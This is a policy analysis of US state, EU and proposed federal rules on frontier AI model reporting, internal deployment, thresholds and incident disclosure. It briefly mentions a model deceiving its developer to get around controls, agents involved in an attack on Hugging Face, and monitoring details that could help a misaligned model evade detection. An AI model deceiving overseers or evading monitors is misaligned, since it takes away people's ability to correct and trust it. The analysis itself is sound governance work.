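California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the basis for the New York and Illinois laws. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. New York later adopted the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard.

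The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused to.

| Law | What triggers a report | What it contains | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
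| California SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model; internal use, normally every three months | Uses, limits and summaries of risk tests; for internal use, a summary of any risk assessment | The public; for internal use, the state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer's safety framework and release reports |
| EU AI Act and Code | Putting a model on the EU market | Technical documentation; a report on the model's abilities, use and risks | The EU's AI Office | A summary of the training data; sometimes a summary of the model report |
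| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a statement of who owns the company | The public; for internal use, an office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a list of the companies that have filed |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages, 2027–28) | As in California, plus a yearly audit | As in California, plus audit results | The public; for internal use, the state's emergency management agency | As in California, plus some audit results |

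California requires a developer's release report to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law. The developer does not have to disclose the model's size, training compute, general benchmark scores or the date staff started using it. Forecasters would already know the release date. The risk summaries are more useful because they can show how good a model is at biology or hacking, but the developer chooses the tests.

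A developer may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The European rules require developers to report much better information, but little of it is public. Under the AI Act, a developer's technical documentation must include the model's parameter count and training compute. The AI Office can request these exact figures, which outsiders may misjudge by a factor of ten or more, but it must keep them confidential. According to Charnock and colleagues, Measure 7.1 of the Code also requires developers to explain the model's past and planned uses, such as helping to build or test other models. Signatories need to publish a summary only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial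 information.

Illinois goes furthest on verification. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the audits start only in January 2028, and they check whether a developer complies with the law, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own framework without reporting how capable its models are.

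State penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $1 million every ten and a half minutes. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations, a tenth of what its original law allowed. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which gives a large company far more reason to comply.

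### Does it matter whether a developer calls a model new?

In California, the duty to publish applies to "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines neither "new" nor "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need another report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* have the same wording.

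Whether a developer calls a release a new model or an update can therefore affect whether it has to report. A new model always needs a report, whereas an update needs one only if it meets the developer's own test. The state can fine a large developer that ignores its published test, but the developer decides how demanding the test is. Google once updated Gemini 1.5 Flash without renaming it, raising its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by 7.5 points. An update of that size might not need a report under a test that considered only new catastrophic risks. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they use.

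The state laws count the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by counting the stages separately. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train a base model and another 0.2 × 10^26 on post-training, the model counts as a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26.

However, developers might be able to get around the threshold through distillation. The state definitions don't mention the computation that a large model uses to write training data for a smaller one. A developer could keep the large model internal and sell a distilled version that counts as below 10^26 FLOP. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain how to read its articles, do include computation for generating synthetic data.

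European rules depend less on what a developer names a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. Signatories of the Code must update their report on a model when they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. A developer can't avoid an update by keeping the same model name, though the public may never see the updated report.

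### GPT-4.1's missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that system cards were voluntary but OpenAI had made transparency commitments to governments. In May, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and was no more intelligent than o3. OpenAI also opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

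OpenAI had a fair point about capability, since GPT-4.1 scored about 5 ECI points below o1, which had come out four months earlier. But OpenAI was applying its own definition of "frontier", and outsiders who wanted to check whether GPT-4.1 raised new risks needed the kind of document OpenAI had decided not to write.

None of the four laws applied to GPT-4.1 at its release. SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report even if it had been in force, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, a later and stronger model, is only 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-4.1 could well have exceeded the European threshold of 10^25, in which case a signatory to the Code would have to send the AI Office a report. The public might still see nothing, since the Code does not require a published summary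 for a model the developer can show is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

A missing report on GPT-4.1 matters little for tracking the frontier, but California's threshold causes a bigger problem with newer models. If Anthropic is right that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP of training, a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under Californian law. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but it could stop doing so for those models without breaking SB 53's rule on release reports.

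By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, which is hard to do with a threshold based on training compute while developers keep their compute secret.

### Models that stay internal

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only if it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. METR could therefore test a model for months without the developer having to publish a report.

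Limited previews are harder to classify as use or evaluation. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could find and fix security flaws, which looks like use. OpenAI may have answered some Codex customers' requests with GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before announcing it. If it did, and the model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, the report would have been due when the trial began, unless OpenAI could show that the trial's main purpose was evaluation.

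A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule", which it can do by telling the office in writing. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the change. Both states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

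The law requires developers to disclose little to the public, as the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows. OpenAI announced the model 11 days after training began, but California's SB 53 did not require the announcement. If training used more than 10^26 FLOP, the state should receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using the model internally. The summary need not include a benchmark score, and the state could not simply release it to a forecaster who asked.

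EU law is less clear. The AI Act's duties mainly cover models that a company puts on the market, and a recital exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A developer might rely on this exemption for a research model, but it would have a weaker case if the model helped to build products for customers.

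Incident reporting has gaps too. California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days of discovery, and New York within 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). But California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but this means more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

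Nobody reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage from the July attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it under this definition only if its agents' behaviour fitted the clause on deception. An incident can fall below the law's reporting threshold even if it would teach outsiders a lot about what unreleased models can do.

Employees might fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, so an OpenAI employee who told METR about a worrying internal model could not count on that protection.

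### How SB 53 has worked so far

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53, the California law, as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies gain the power to check their claims. According to the report, California still needs stronger ways to evaluate models and has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

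That is a fair list of unfinished work, but it includes little about results. Some of the people involved have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at the Californian office that receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. Their knowledge is useful, but the public should also have evidence from people without ties to these organisations.

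The law's confidentiality rules make that evidence hard to get. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines and anonymises incidents, so a reader might learn that four occurred without learning which models caused them. New York's first such report is due in 2028, and the office there can add anything it considers relevant to safety. That office can also consider new reporting or publication requirements without waiting for another law. This power is probably the easiest way for any of the three states to make developers publish more about internal models.

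### What would a better report contain?

Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal because neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies which facts about internal models developers should disclose. They define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include AI research, generating training data and evaluating other models.

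Earlier papers considered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Charnock and colleagues also include released models, because a model that helps train its successor can do damage whether or not customers have access to it. They call models without public access "unreleased models" and treat them as a related but separate problem. Their definition makes sense for managing risk, but forecasters care more about unreleased models because they can test released ones themselves.

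The proposal has 15 questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, and what share of the computing for running models they use.
- **Usage:** what staff use them for, and how long the models work without human direction.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors and restricts them, and how it has tested those safeguards.
- **Governance:** who has access, which uses are forbidden, and what the company does when a model behaves badly.

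Charnock and colleagues would start with four of the questions, which they think companies could answer with little effort. These cover what behaviour the company watches for, what safeguards it has, how much of the training process human experts review, and how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models. The answer to the last would help forecasters most. With even a brief answer, such as "our best internal model is far better at mathematics than anything we sell", they would have known in September 2026 that Astra was not OpenAI's most advanced model.

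They prefer a separate periodic report to another section in the system card, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A large jump in capability would call for a full report. If little had changed, the company could mostly confirm the previous one.

Charnock and colleagues mostly do not specify which facts belong in the public summary and which in the confidential version, and for now they would let the companies decide. A company could therefore comply by publishing a few general sentences, which is the proposal's main weakness as a way of informing the public.

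Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies protect trade secrets by giving sensitive facts, such as how an internal model is related to public ones, to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. This seems a good compromise for forecasters, who can correct a trend line later if they get accurate dates.

Security is a harder problem because a detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help a thief, or help a misaligned model evade detection. The proposal separates training methods, which a company can usually describe safely, from specific monitors and filters, which it should describe only through secure channels. Neither exception would stop a company from publishing a general comparison of its internal and public models.

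Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only rough figures on computing, or giving exact figures only to regulators, to avoid pushing rivals to speed up. Either option would reduce that pressure by keeping the public less well informed, so neither really resolves the conflict between informing the public and not speeding up rivals.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the answers. Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its models' risks, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic while the fines are so small and few outsiders have access to the models. Independent audits would make the record more trustworthy.

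Large developers already have to prepare risk summaries for California, so publishing them with the sensitive parts removed should take only modest extra work.

### The federal position in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to publish such reports. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Accord is not legally enforceable, so a developer that missed the deadline would be more likely to anger the administration than to be fined.

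The administration also appears to review models before release. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring federal approval would, in effect, formalize the administration's current approach. The administration has not published its review framework, so outsiders can't tell what developers must submit or which models it covers. OpenAI or Anthropic may be telling federal officials about an advance months before the public hears of it.

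In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for binding rules, including independent audits and testing before both internal and external use. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. The letter does not specify which results the public should see.

Congress has three main proposals. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. That version would have required developers to publish information about frontier models, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers. It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed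 an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

News reports differ on what would determine a developer's duties under the July bill. WLRN reports that the audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources, while *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that duties would depend on what a system can do. A rule based on capability could cover a strong model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but it would need an agreed way to measure capability, and developers would know the results before the government did.

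The July bill is based on an earlier draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Trahan has since revised the bill, and none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, but this would not by itself cover models kept inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need to measure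 the progress of unreleased models regularly. Forecasters lack this information, and CAISI might still keep it confidential, as California does with its risk summaries.

Developers are trying to influence the outcome. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He strongly favours tougher regulation, so his judgment is partly political. But a company that publicly asks for regulation may still prefer rules that are easy to comply with.

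Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would rise by about 21 points in that time, more than the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.
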